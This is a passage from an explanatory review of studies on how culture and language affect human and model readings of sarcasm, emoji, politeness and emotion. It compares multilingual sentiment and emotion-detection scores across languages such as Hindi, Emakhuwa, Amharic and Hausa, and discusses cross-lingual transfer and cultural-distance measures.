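| German | 3.7% | 12.1% | 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 13.9% | 15.3% | 7.7% |
| French | 19.5% | 12.2% | 13.7% |

Generation divided readers more than nationality did in every language except French. Even the largest difference in the table is small, with the index for French rising only from 0.17 to 0.20. Random groups were nearly as polarised as real ones, so individual differences again account for most of the disagreement. The index is also rather noisy, because about five people judged each reply and a national "group" was often just one person.

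National differences may be larger when the irony is local. When most Indian annotators found a reply ironic, the index comparing them with everyone else was 0.50 for Indian replies and 0.35 to 0.39 for replies from the other four countries. Indian annotators may have noticed irony in the Indian replies that others missed. But the index for Indian replies was also 0.42 to 0.46 when British, Irish or Australian annotators found them ironic, so these replies seem to have been harder for everyone to agree on.

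None of these annotators knew what the writer had meant. So Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, asked people for their own tweets. Thirty British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34, each supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones. Other people then tried to pick out the sarcastic tweets. One group of these readers matched the writer in age, gender, country and native command of English, and the other groups each differed in just one of these. The table shows the readers' F1 for finding the sarcastic tweets from the text alone.

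| Readers | Tweets by British women | Tweets by American men |
|---|---|---|
| Same background as the writer | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Over 45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Other gender | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Other country (UK or US) | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Fluent but not native in English | 0.55 | 0.43 |

American women understood sarcasm in British women's tweets almost as well as British women did, and British men understood sarcasm in American men's tweets about as well as American men did. The paper's abstract lists country as a significant factor, but the results show no significant effect of country on its own. Age mattered for the British women's tweets. Non-native readers did worse with both sets, although for the American men's tweets only the drop in precision was statistically significant.

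Older and non-native readers recognized about as many of the British women's sarcastic tweets as the matched readers did. They scored lower because they mistook sincere tweets for sarcasm more often. A sentiment dataset with many such annotators could therefore have negative labels on genuinely happy messages.

Oprea and Magdy's result applies to two countries that share a language and much of their television. Their paper also describes an earlier study by Joshi and colleagues, in which Indian and American annotators disagreed about sarcasm more between the two nationalities than within each one. In Oprea and Magdy's own study, even readers of the same age, gender and country as the writer often couldn't tell from one tweet whether the writer was being sarcastic.

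### Emoji in the UK and China

The largest national difference in any of these studies is in how people read an emoji. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, showed 24 emoji to 270 English and 253 Chinese adults. The emoji represented six emotions in the designs of Apple, Android, Windows and WeChat. Participants labelled each one as happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful or disgusted. The table gives the percentage who chose the intended emotion, averaged over the four designs and for WeChat alone.

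| Intended emotion | English, all designs | Chinese, all designs | English, WeChat | Chinese, WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 97 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Surprised | 93 | 81 | 79 | 84 |
| Angry | 90 | 74 | 74 | 82 |
| Sad | 96 | 59 | 91 | 57 |
| Fearful | 54 | 42 | 54 | 30 |
| Disgusted | 46 | 44 | 50 | 63 |

Sadness has by far the biggest gap. The Chinese participants were less familiar with the sad emoji, but familiarity explained only about 7% of the difference. The fear figures look unreliable because the averages imply a gap of 12 points, while the paper's statistical model estimates about 5.

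Chinese participants did better than English ones on WeChat's surprised, angry and disgusted faces. This resembles the in-group advantage that some researchers have found with voices, except that the familiar element is the app rather than the accent. Chen and colleagues concluded that platform didn't explain the cultural differences, but their test could hardly have detected this pattern. They checked whether the two nationalities saw different platforms, when everyone saw all four, instead of checking whether the gap between the nationalities changed from one platform to another.

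"Accuracy" is also a questionable word here, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats the designer's intention as the right answer. A Chinese user who sends a smile to be sarcastic is not making a mistake. Participants had little trouble with the happy emoji in the experiment, but "sarcastic" wasn't among the options, and there was no accompanying message to suggest sarcasm. Another reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues recruited participants partly through Facebook, which mainland China blocks, so some of the Chinese participants may well have lived abroad.

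Older people were less accurate with four of the six emotions. Age and nationality mattered about equally for anger, but age mattered slightly more for surprise and nationality much more for sadness. Nationality, familiarity and platform together accounted for 21% of the variation in answers about the sad emoji, and 6% or less for each of the other emojis. So even for the sad emoji, most of the variation was among people of the same nationality.

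### When mild praise means no

Most people would expect cultural misunderstandings to involve politeness, but hate speech and emoji are poor tests of it. "It's an interesting proposal" can be sincere praise or a refusal, depending on what else people would have said if they had liked or hated the proposal.

Imagine two offices where managers like half of all proposals (the numbers are invented). In the blunt office, managers use the phrase for 60% of the proposals they like and for 10% of those they dislike, because they usually just say no. In the indirect office, managers greet most good proposals with much warmer praise. They use the phrase for 20% of the proposals they like and 80% of those they dislike. When someone hears the phrase, the chance that the manager likes the proposal is:

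Blunt office: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86

Indirect office: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.20

The dictionary meaning is the same in both offices, but an employee who moves from the blunt office to the indirect one will mistake refusals for encouragement. A model trained on equal numbers of proposals from both offices, without knowing which office each came from, would put the chance at 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.47. That estimate is wrong for both offices, and training on more messages from the same mixture wouldn't correct it.

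A reader therefore needs to know what people in a given setting normally say. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It combined six situations, such as offering food or giving critical feedback, with eight relationships, such as husband and wife or boss and employee. For each of the 48 combinations, an OpenAI model wrote an opening line and five possible replies with much the same content but different styles, ranging for example from boastful to humble. Twenty-four people from eight countries chose the reply that best fitted their own norms.

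Dutch participants preferred direct replies and Japanese participants polite ones, as earlier research would suggest. Nigerians tended to insist that a guest accept food or a gift. In some cultures a guest should refuse food at first and then accept it, so a host can infer very little from the first "no, thank you". Where people refuse only when they aren't hungry, a host can take the same words literally.

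The relationship changed the preferred reply too. Indian participants favoured expressing thanks at work more than at home, where family members expect help from one another as a duty. A son in such a family who doesn't thank his father probably isn't ungrateful, but a colleague who leaves out the thanks may well be annoyed.

With three participants per country, these findings are illustrations rather than estimates. The conversations were in English, and people may follow different norms of politeness in their first language. Havaldar and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on the same choices, and the models chose an accepted reply 64% of the time for the US but only 49% for India. The scoring was lenient because it accepted a range of replies. In the paper's example, three of the five replies would count as correct, so a random guess would succeed 60% of the time.

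### Who is speaking, to whom, and where

People from the same culture also read a message differently when they know different things about the conversation. *Emojis as socio-emotional cues in EFL learning*, a review by Akhter, Alzahrani and colleagues (2026), gives the invented example of a teacher who adds a smiling face to "Please revise the final sentence". The smile could be encouraging, or it could seem patronising if the student has just complained about being stuck. The review also describes an experiment in which 368 students judged a welcome email from an instructor. Emoji made the instructor seem more caring but less competent and less trustworthy.

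The sender's identity also affects how people read a message. *A Systematic Review of Emoji* (Bai, Dan and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which people judged messages with affectionate emoji as more appropriate when they came from women than from men. An annotator who sees only the text can't make this distinction and may imagine a sender.

People can also read the same emoji differently depending on the device, because each company draws its own version. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 53% of the English participants recognised disgust in the Android design, but only 34% did in the Windows one. That 19-point gap is much larger than the two-point gap between English and Chinese participants for disgust overall.

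Some context is common knowledge in one country but not elsewhere. One CREHate post mentions the repeal of "377A". Singaporeans would know this as the law against sex between men, but a South African annotator might have no idea what the post is about. Reading the earlier messages in the thread wouldn't necessarily help.

To test whether context helps, Oprea and Magdy repeated their experiment with links to the tweets instead of the bare text, so readers could look at the writer's profile and the surrounding tweets. The gap between native and non-native readers was no longer statistically significant. Older readers still did worse than the matched readers on the British women's tweets, scoring 0.54 against 0.64.

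The extra context did not help the matched readers overall. They found 72% of the British women's sarcastic tweets instead of 63%, but their precision fell from 65% to 58% because they also mistook more sincere tweets for sarcasm.

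## How much does accuracy vary between languages, and why?

Native speakers disagree about many messages, so no system can match all of them in any language. Systems also do far better in some languages than in others. The BRIGHTER collection of emotion datasets has nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages from seven language families, and roughly 15 to 17 of those languages are low-resource. The language model Qwen2.5-72B got a macro-F1 of 79.7 out of 100 on the Hindi texts, 55.7 on the English texts and 20.4 on the Emakhuwa texts.

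These scores are much higher for Hindi than for English, but much of the difference comes from the tests. It is hard to believe that the model understands Hindi so much better.

### Where the texts and labels come from

Muhammad and colleagues took emotional texts from whatever sources were available. The English texts are mostly personal stories from Reddit, the Chinese ones are posts from Weibo, and the Yorùbá ones are news. Some of the Hausa texts are tweets from AfriSenti with new labels. Algerian Arabic is mainly a spoken language, so the team translated a French novel into it. For Hindi and Marathi, annotators made up emotional sentences on a given topic, such as family, and the team added a few hundred from ChatGPT. A sentence written to express joy probably shows it more plainly than a headline does.

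The number of annotators varied as well. English had 122 crowd workers, with 5 to 30 rating each text, while most of the African languages had three annotators in total. This affects what a label means, because an emotion's average rating has to be above 0.5. Two faint ratings of 1 are enough with three annotators (an average of 0.67) but not with five (0.4).

To check reliability, the team randomly split each text's ratings into two halves, derived a label from each half, and counted how often the two labels matched. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. Every language scored above 60%, and some scored above 90%. However, the measure doesn't correct for chance agreement. If few texts in a language express fear, the two labels will usually match because both are "no fear". Scores also tend to be higher when more people rate each text.

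The number of emotions per text also affects accuracy. In the Hindi test set, 77% of texts carry one emotion and 6% carry several. In the English set, 39% carry one and 49% carry several, so a system has more emotions to find and can miss more of them. But this can't explain the lowest scores. In Igbo, 74% of the test texts carry a single emotion, and Qwen2.5-72B still scored only 37.4. Ukrainian has a similar mix to Emakhuwa, with about half the texts expressing no emotion and almost none expressing several, yet the model scored 54.8 on Ukrainian.

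The wording of the prompt can change which language a model scores higher on, even though its knowledge of both languages stays the same. Belay, Ameer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on the same collection of texts in 11 languages. When they asked Gemma-3-27B only to think step by step, it scored 49.6 on Amharic and 21.2 on English. When they asked it to consider whether the event mattered to the writer, who caused it and whether the writer could cope, it scored 50.8 on Amharic and 56.4 on English.

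### One set of headlines in two languages

One comparison in BRIGHTER avoids most of these problems. The Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, and the two sets have practically the same labels. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.4 in Portuguese and 20.4 in Emakhuwa. Three of the other four models also did about twice as well in Portuguese, and the fourth, Dolly-v2-12B, did badly in both. Both versions describe the same events in the same country, so cultural distance can hardly explain the difference.

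A baseline that ignores the text scores about 16 in either language, so reading the text added about 4 points to the model's score in Emakhuwa and 24 in Portuguese.

On these figures, language accounts for about 20 of the 35 points between English and Emakhuwa, and other factors, such as sparser emotions in the headlines, account for the other 15. The split is rough because some emotion may have been lost in translation and the labels seem to come from people who read the Portuguese, either of which would make the Emakhuwa test harder. Still, this is much better evidence about language than a comparison of Reddit stories with headlines.

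### What the best systems achieved

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that took most of its data from BRIGHTER. The contest added four Ethiopian languages, for 32 in total, and more than 200 teams submitted final results. In one track, teams could train on labelled texts in the test language, while in another they could train only on other languages. The table shows the best scores in each track beside those of Qwen2.5-72B, which had only a prompt with eight labelled examples.

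| Language | Labelled training texts | Qwen2.5-72B | Best with training in the language | Best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2,556 | 79.7 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Russian | 2,679 | 73.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Tatar | 1,000 | 51.6 | 84.6 | 78.9 |
| English | 2,768 | 55.7 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Amharic | 3,549 | – | 77.3 | 66.1 |
| Hausa | 2,145 | 43.8 | 75.1 | 70.9 |
| Igbo | 2,880 | 37.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
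| Mozambican Portuguese | 1,546 | 40.4 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Yorùbá | 2,992 | 25.0 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| Swahili | 3,307 | 27.4 | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| Emakhuwa | 1,551 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The winners in most languages combined several large language models, some of them fine-tuned, so these scores are well above what a single model would get. Even the best team still scored 50 points lower on Emakhuwa than on English.

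Different teams won in different languages, but scores also vary widely between languages when the system is the same. Sahil and Jamatia (2025), in *Team A at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, trained the same design on 13 languages and got scores from 89 for Hindi to 56 for Moroccan Arabic. Chinese scored 61, below Hausa and Amharic (both 68), although models have vastly more Chinese text to learn from. The Chinese score for joy was 87, but disgust, fear and surprise were all below 50. A few emotions that are rare or hard to spot in one dataset can cause a low average.

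The contest also had a track for intensity, on which cultures seem to agree less than on valence. Consistent with this, the organisers' fine-tuned baseline did worse in Hausa than in English, especially on intensity. Its score for naming emotions fell from 0.71 to 0.60, while the correlation between its intensity ratings and people's fell from 0.64 to 0.27. But for the winning teams, both measures fell by only 0.07. Intensity may be harder to learn in Hausa, but a strong enough system seems able to learn it.

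### Fine-tuned and prompted models

*Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (Belay, Gete and colleagues, 2025) compares small models fine-tuned on labelled texts with larger models given only a prompt. The texts come from EthioEmo, a dataset with between 5,600 and 6,200 texts in each of four Ethiopian languages. The small models include XLM-RoBERTa, which is a general multilingual model, AfroXLMR-76L, which is XLM-RoBERTa trained further on African languages, and AfroXLMR-Social, which had still more training on tweets and news.

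| Model | Amharic | Oromo | Somali | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 63.7 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 13.3 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned | 68.5 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.1 |
| AfroXLMR-Social, fine-tuned | 70.7 | 60.7 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 46.7 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 34.8 |

AfroXLMR-Social, a small model, averaged 61.6, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 42.7. The small model had thousands of examples of how these particular annotators distinguish annoyance from anger, and GPT-4.1-mini had none, so the gap doesn't prove that the small model understands the languages better. Adding five examples to the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's average by less than a point.

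On the 2026 sentiment dataset from *SAINT*, fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones in Hausa and Amharic but worse in German and English. Yimam, Belay and colleagues collected about 1,500 to 1,900 posts in each of the four languages, and one expert per language labeled them positive, negative or neutral. The scores are weighted F1, which gives common classes more weight than rare ones.

| | Hausa | Amharic | German | English |
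|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 93.0 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Best prompted model | 66.7 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 72.7 |

The fine-tuned models score far higher on the two African languages than on English. The English posts all came from debates about vaccination, and the Hausa posts covered politics, religion and identity, so the ranking is again weak evidence of a difference between the languages themselves. A fine-tuned model can also learn one expert's labelling habits, which would raise its score on a test that the same expert labelled.

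### Where newer models have caught up

Most of the prompted models discussed so far date from 2024 or early 2025, and more recent ones have closed some of the gap. In the 11-language study by Belay and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 55.1 on English, 46.9 on Hausa and 38.5 on Amharic. With the same prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 58.3 on English, 60.4 on Hausa and 48.0 on Amharic. It did about as well on Hausa as on English, and its gap between English and Amharic was about 10 points, compared with 17 for Llama. The English score is uncertain, as it varied by 7.5 points between runs. GPT-5-mini also scored far below the contest winners on Amharic, who reached 77.3 using training data, although it was tested on only a sample of the test texts.

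In Setswana, prompted models have overtaken fine-tuned ones. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports a macro-F1 of 53.6 for the best fine-tuned model on positive, negative and neutral tweets. GPT-5 scored 56.8 with no examples and 62.2 with a few. Gemini 3 scored 57 with or without examples. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the gap between Setswana and higher-scoring languages may now be smaller.

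Progress on other tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to sentiment. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than in African languages on average, over seven tasks and 14 languages. But Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Models can evidently read Swahili, and the SemEval teams had more training texts for it than for English, yet the best team scored 38.6. Rare emotions or inconsistent labels probably explain at least part of the low score.

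### What could cause the gap

A shortage of pretraining text is the best-supported explanation for lower accuracy in some languages. The Emakhuwa translations show that language matters, but not which feature of the language is responsible. The Ethiopian results are better evidence of the cause because XLM-RoBERTa and AfroXLMR-76L learned from the same labelled texts and differ mainly in the extra African text that AfroXLMR-76L had seen, though they may also differ in size. AfroXLMR-76L averaged 55.1, compared with 37.0 for XLM-RoBERTa. The gain was 40 points in Tigrinya but only 5 in Amharic, where XLM-RoBERTa already did well. The extra African text made little difference on the easier task in SAINT, where the two models scored within three points of each other in both Amharic and Hausa when fine-tuned on one language at a time.

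The way text is split up could also affect accuracy. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers build this list from training text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a rare language may be split into five or six fragments that mean nothing on their own. The model then has to combine the fragments before it can learn that the word is unpleasant. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence here is thin. Belay and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3-27B beat the larger Llama and Mistral models partly because its list has 256,000 entries. With the prompt about the writer's situation, Gemma averaged 59.5 over the 11 languages, compared with 56.6 for Llama. But with the plain step-by-step prompt, Gemma averaged 31.5 and Llama 56.2, even though the token lists were the same. A proper test would train one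 model twice on the same text, using a different list each time.

An unfamiliar script is a more extreme version of the problem, because a model may have hardly any tokens for it. Amharic uses the Ethiopic script, while Hausa mostly uses the Latin alphabet. The SAINT team fine-tuned several models that had been trained mainly on English or German. All of them scored about 68 on Amharic, while the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa scored about 87. The scores near 68 are so similar that the English and German models may have been giving almost every text the same label. On Hausa, these models did as well as XLM-RoBERTa, scoring between 86 and 89. It seems that a model can be fine-tuned to classify Hausa comments without much earlier training on Hausa, as long as it has tokens for the letters. However, XLM-RoBERTa was trained on Amharic text, so the comparison doesn't entirely separate the effect of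 script from that of vocabulary.

Sharing a script isn't enough for training in one language to improve results in another. In a further experiment, Belay and colleagues trained AfroXLMR-Social either on the three other Ethiopian languages or only on the one with the same script. Amharic scored 60.2 with all three and 59.3 with Tigrinya alone. Oromo, which uses the Latin alphabet, scored 52.3 with all three but 41.4 with Somali alone. Amharic and Tigrinya are closely related, so their shared vocabulary may matter more than their shared script. None of these studies measured the effect of unusual spellings, which would require testing the same messages in both standard and informal spelling.

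In many languages the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word, but people often leave out the marks that show it. In Igbo, *akwa* can mean crying, cloth, an egg or a bed, depending on the tone, so without tone marks a reader needs context to tell whether the word expresses sadness. Missing tone marks may help explain the low scores for Igbo and Yorùbá, but both languages are also scarce in pretraining data. Hausa has tones that its ordinary spelling doesn't mark, yet GPT-5-mini did as well on Hausa as on English, so a model can overcome the lack of tone marks. Researchers could measure the effect of leaving them out by testing models on the same Yorùbá texts with and without them.

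A shortage of labelled examples is the easiest cause to measure, and it matters much more in some languages than in others. In the SemEval table, training in the test language raised scores by 10 to 12 points in Emakhuwa, Amharic and Yorùbá and by less than 3 in English, but didn't raise them in Igbo. Fewer teams entered the track without such training, which may exaggerate the gains. But a shortage of labels doesn't explain how the languages ranked in that contest. Tatar scored 84.6 with 1,000 training texts, while Swahili scored 38.6 with 3,307.

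Labelled examples sometimes help by training a model to name an emotion instead of defaulting to none. In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) prompted the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B, which labelled about 97% of Emakhuwa texts and 86% of Zulu texts as having no emotion. Training on labelled texts from seven languages raised its score from 2.0 to 19.2 on Emakhuwa and from 13.7 to 27.1 on Zulu. None of the training texts were in Zulu, so the improvement there can't come from learning Zulu emotion words. The model may have learned to name an emotion even when its confidence was low. Its Emakhuwa score is still very low, close to that of the baseline, which ignores the text.

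More detailed labels can help too. When Belay and colleagues trained AfroXLMR-Social on how strong each emotion was as well as whether it was present, the model's score rose by 11 points in Amharic but by less than 2 in Oromo.

Finally, a model may have been trained on the language but not on the kind of text. AfroXLMR-Social, which differs from AfroXLMR-76L mainly in its extra training on tweets and news, averaged 6.5 points higher on EthioEmo, which consists of tweets and news. Some of this gain may come from the extra text being in African languages rather than from its subject, since Oromo gained 11 points and Amharic only 2. There is a similar hint in SAINT. When the team added training posts from the other three languages, on other subjects, AfroXLMR-Social fell from 69.9 to 54.9 on the English posts, which were about vaccination, but rose from 54.9 to 71.3 on the German posts, which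 covered a mixture of topics. A clearer test would change the subject and keep the language the same.

### Why instructions in English often work better

Muhammad and colleagues gave models the untranslated BRIGHTER texts with instructions either in English or in the language of the text. Models generally did better with English instructions. The difference was especially large for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa, where Dolly-v2-12B and Llama-3.3-70B did poorly with instructions in the same language as the text. The exception was Algerian Arabic, for which Qwen2.5-72B did better with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic.

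The simplest explanation is that developers train models to follow instructions mostly in English. A model that handles Emakhuwa poorly can misinterpret instructions written in it, as well as the message it has to classify. That would explain why the weaker models lost the most accuracy. The translated emotion words may also differ slightly in meaning from the English ones, leading the model to identify a different emotion.

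Earlier research cited by Shernazarov and colleagues suggests that models may also do part of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the text. Belay and colleagues observed similar behaviour in GPT models, which often translated Amharic and Tigrinya texts into English before labelling them, even though the prompt told them not to, and then frequently answered that there was no emotion. This can't explain all the errors, since the same study found that GPT-4.1-mini reported too many emotions more often than too few, except for disgust.

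Many researchers now write their prompts in English, whatever language they are testing, because English prompts give higher scores. Accuracy may be lower than those scores for someone who writes to a chatbot entirely in Hausa.

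## Does cultural distance lower accuracy apart from the shortage of data?

A shortage of text explains a good part of the accuracy gap between languages, but cultural differences in how people express feelings may explain some of the rest. Researchers look for this effect by training a model on labelled data in one language (the source) and using it in another (the target), a method called cross-lingual transfer. If culture matters, accuracy should fall more when the cultures of the two languages differ more.

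The effect of culture is hard to isolate because languages culturally far from English usually differ from it in other ways too. Amharic has a different script, few related words and much less text online, so any of these differences could explain a low score, as could culture. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), better English training data also improved models in other languages, but the gain shrank as languages became less similar to English, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.70 on two measures of distance. Spanish and French gained the most, and Bengali and Arabic much less. Ranking these languages by cultural distance would probably have given a similar order, so a researcher who did so could have mistaken an effect of language for one of culture.

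### Measuring how far apart two cultures are

One way to measure cultural distance is with surveys of values. The best known comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions. These are power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (Hofstede's term for valuing competition over care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence (how freely people follow their desires). A simple way to calculate the distance between two countries is to square their difference on each dimension, add the squares and take the square root. Two countries that differ by 30 points on individualism and 40 on power distance, and match on the rest, are √(30² + 40²) = 50 points apart.

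Two cultures that differ by 40 points on power distance would count as equally far apart if the 40 points were on indulgence, although attitudes to power seem more likely to affect how an employee words a complaint. The scores describe what people value, and people with similar values can still have different habits of politeness. The scores are also national averages, and a language such as Spanish is spoken in many countries.

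The other approach looks for traces of culture in the language itself. Sun, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks*, proposed three such measures:

- **Context level.** An English speaker asks "Did you eat lunch?", while a Korean speaker can leave out "you". The team calculated what share of the words in a large body of news text are pronouns, and divided the target language's share by the source's. If the shares are 2% and 8% (invented figures), the ratio is 0.25. The team did the same for verbs.
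- **Literal translation.** "Like father, like son" has a word-for-word French equivalent, but the Japanese version is "A frog's child is a frog". The measure is the share of words in common phrases that survive translation with a dictionary.
- **Emotion words.** A word vector is a list of numbers that places words used in similar contexts close together. The team lined up two languages' vectors using ordinary words, then measured how far apart the words for 24 emotions ended up. The emotions came from the study of colexification by Jackson and colleagues.

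These measures pick up more than culture. Turkish stands apart from the other languages on verbs, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how much information Turkish packs into verb endings. That is a fact about grammar. Spanish speakers also leave out pronouns, largely because the verb ending shows who is acting. The phrase measure relies on an automatic list of word combinations, and in four European languages only 19% of the two-word combinations and 4% of the three-word ones appeared in a list of real idioms. (Scores based on the real idioms were very similar, though, with a correlation of 0.92.)

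Different measures of cultural distance can also give different results for the same pair of cultures. German has one of the highest shares of pronouns and Japanese one of the lowest, so they are far apart on context level. But *Cultural Compass* (Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) plotted countries by their Hofstede scores, and Germany and Japan were close together. A finding that "cultural distance" lowers accuracy may therefore depend on which measure the researchers chose.

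### Using culture to choose a source language

Sun and colleagues tested their measures on the problem of choosing which language to train a sentiment system on when the target language has no labelled data. Trying every candidate takes a lot of computing. The team tested every pairing of 16 languages by fine-tuning a small multilingual model on positive and negative reviews in one language at a time and testing it on each of the others. They then trained a second program to predict which training languages would work best for a language it hadn't seen.

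The score for these predictions is mean average precision. If the three best sources are 1st, 3rd and 4th in the predicted ranking, precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which averages 0.81. The table gives the mean of this average over all target languages, multiplied by 100, for sentiment and for parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence).

| Information used for the ranking | Sentiment | Parsing |
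|---|---|---|
| Dataset size, vocabulary and linguistic distances | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| The same, plus the three cultural measures | 76.0 | 61.7 |
| The same, plus two of them (no emotion words) | 77.7 | 58.2 |
| Learned language vectors | 71.1 | 43.0 |
| Learned language vectors, plus the three cultural measures | 74.3 | 49.7 |

The cultural measures improved the choice of source for sentiment in both versions, but for parsing they helped only the version that was doing badly. This is roughly what we'd expect if they capture something about how people express feelings. But the emotion words, which ought to matter most for sentiment, lowered the sentiment score in one version and helped with parsing in both. The gain from 71.3 to 76.0 is also less reliable than it looks, because it is an average over 16 languages and a single language rising from 0.25 to 1 on the 0-to-1 scale could account for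 all of it.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues cut the datasets to the same size and the same mix of labels. Training on Arabic then gave better results for Turkish than training on Korean or Japanese, although those two languages are grammatically more like Turkish. The team attributes this to the long history shared by Arabic and Turkish speakers. That history also left Turkish with many Arabic loanwords, so shared vocabulary could be part of the explanation. With only three candidates, Arabic also had a one-in-three chance of ranking first by chance alone.

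Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to offensive language, using nine datasets whose annotators' countries were known. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on the other eight, giving 72 pairs. Adding Hofstede scores raised the precision of the ranking from 47.5 to 51.2 with the standard information, and from 51.7 to 70.3 with the learned vectors. Hofstede scores alone gave a precision of 53.7, compared with 40.0 for linguistic distances. The precision of Hofstede scores alone was similar for sentiment (55.8) but much lower for parsing (34.5).

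The Hofstede scores may have helped simply by identifying each country. Each country has its own fixed set of six numbers, so the ranking program could use them to recognise the American dataset, for example, and learn that it is generally good to train on. Shuffling the scores among the nine countries would test this. If the shuffled scores helped as much as the real ones, the benefit wouldn't come from culture.

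*Cultural Compass* also weakens one of Sun and colleagues' results. In the earlier study, a "pragmatic" group of measures predicted the best sources for sentiment better than any other group, scoring 73.0. But the group included the variety of each dataset's vocabulary as well as the three cultural measures. Zhou and colleagues found that the score was only 41.8 without vocabulary variety. This objection does not apply to the gains in the table, because the standard information there already included vocabulary variety.

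Someone who only wants an accurate system doesn't need to know why a source language works. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes research in which choosing the source by linguistic distance gave significantly better results than always using English. But *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes that even a theoretically perfect source is useless to a model that can't represent its script or vocabulary, so the study ranks sources using the model's internal representations.

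All this applies to fine-tuning. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied models given examples from another language only in the prompt, and found no strong link between linguistic similarity and success for most combinations of task and model. Rules for choosing training data may therefore be poor guides to choosing prompt examples.

### A regression that separates culture from data

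Liu, Yang and Wang (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer*, made the most direct attempt to separate the causes. They tested seven small multilingual models on five languages, in more than 300 runs, and analysed the scores with a linear mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates the effect of several factors at once and allows for the fact that runs with the same model, for instance, tend to resemble one another. A simple regression of this kind, written here for illustration, would be:

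score = β₀ + β₁ × culture + β₂ × language + β₃ × data + u(model) + v(pair) + ε

- **score** is how well one model, trained on one language, does on another in a single run.
- **β₀** is the starting point, the predicted score when everything else in the equation is zero.
- **culture** is the cultural distance between source and target, and **β₁** is the change in score for each unit of it. If culture does harm of its own, β₁ is negative.
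- **language** is the linguistic distance between them, with its own effect, **β₂**.
- **data** is the amount of text in the target language that the model saw in pretraining, and **β₃** should be positive.
- **u(model)** raises or lowers all of one model's scores, since some models are simply better than others.
- **v(pair)** does the same for each pair of languages, and absorbs unmeasured peculiarities such as an easy test set.
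- **ε** is whatever variation is left, such as luck in the training run.

The terms u and v are called random intercepts, and the method is named for mixing them with ordinary effects like β₁. Researchers choose which random intercepts to include to suit the question. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals people draw from stories, includes one for each language pair, while *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) includes one for each language model.

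As an invented example, suppose β₁ is −0.10 and cultural distance runs from 0 to 1. Two target languages are equally far from English linguistically and have equal amounts of text, but their cultural distances are 0.3 and 0.8. The regression predicts that the language at 0.8 will score 0.05 lower.

Liu and colleagues found that cultural distance significantly predicted worse transfer, even after their regression allowed for the other factors in it. They also call cultural misalignment "the principal structural bottleneck", which is a much stronger claim. A statistically significant effect can still be smaller than the effects of language and data. Culture would be the principal bottleneck only if typical cultural differences lowered accuracy more than typical differences in either of those.

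### What the models know but don't use

Liu and colleagues also used probing, a way to find out what information a model holds. Researchers feed texts to the model, record its internal numbers and train a simple classifier to predict a property of the texts from those numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain information about that property, whether or not the model uses it.

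The probes showed that the small models encode cultural distinctions, but the models failed to use them to label sentiment correctly in high-context cultures, where people leave more of their meaning to be inferred from the situation. Ordinary training would produce this result, which Liu and colleagues call a paradox. In the invented example of the blunt and indirect offices, a model could identify which office each message came from and still mislabel a message from the indirect one, because it had not learned from the blunt office's labels that mild praise can be a refusal.

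If that is the reason, a few labelled examples from the target culture should help a lot. An earlier study of offensive language in English, Chinese and Korean provides some evidence for this, as a few examples partly reduced culture-specific biases.

However, when each culture in a study has its own language, a probe for culture can seem to detect Japanese culture just by recognising Japanese characters. A more convincing probe would have to distinguish, for example, messages by Mexicans from messages by Spaniards without relying on place names or local vocabulary.

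### Hate speech in 14 languages

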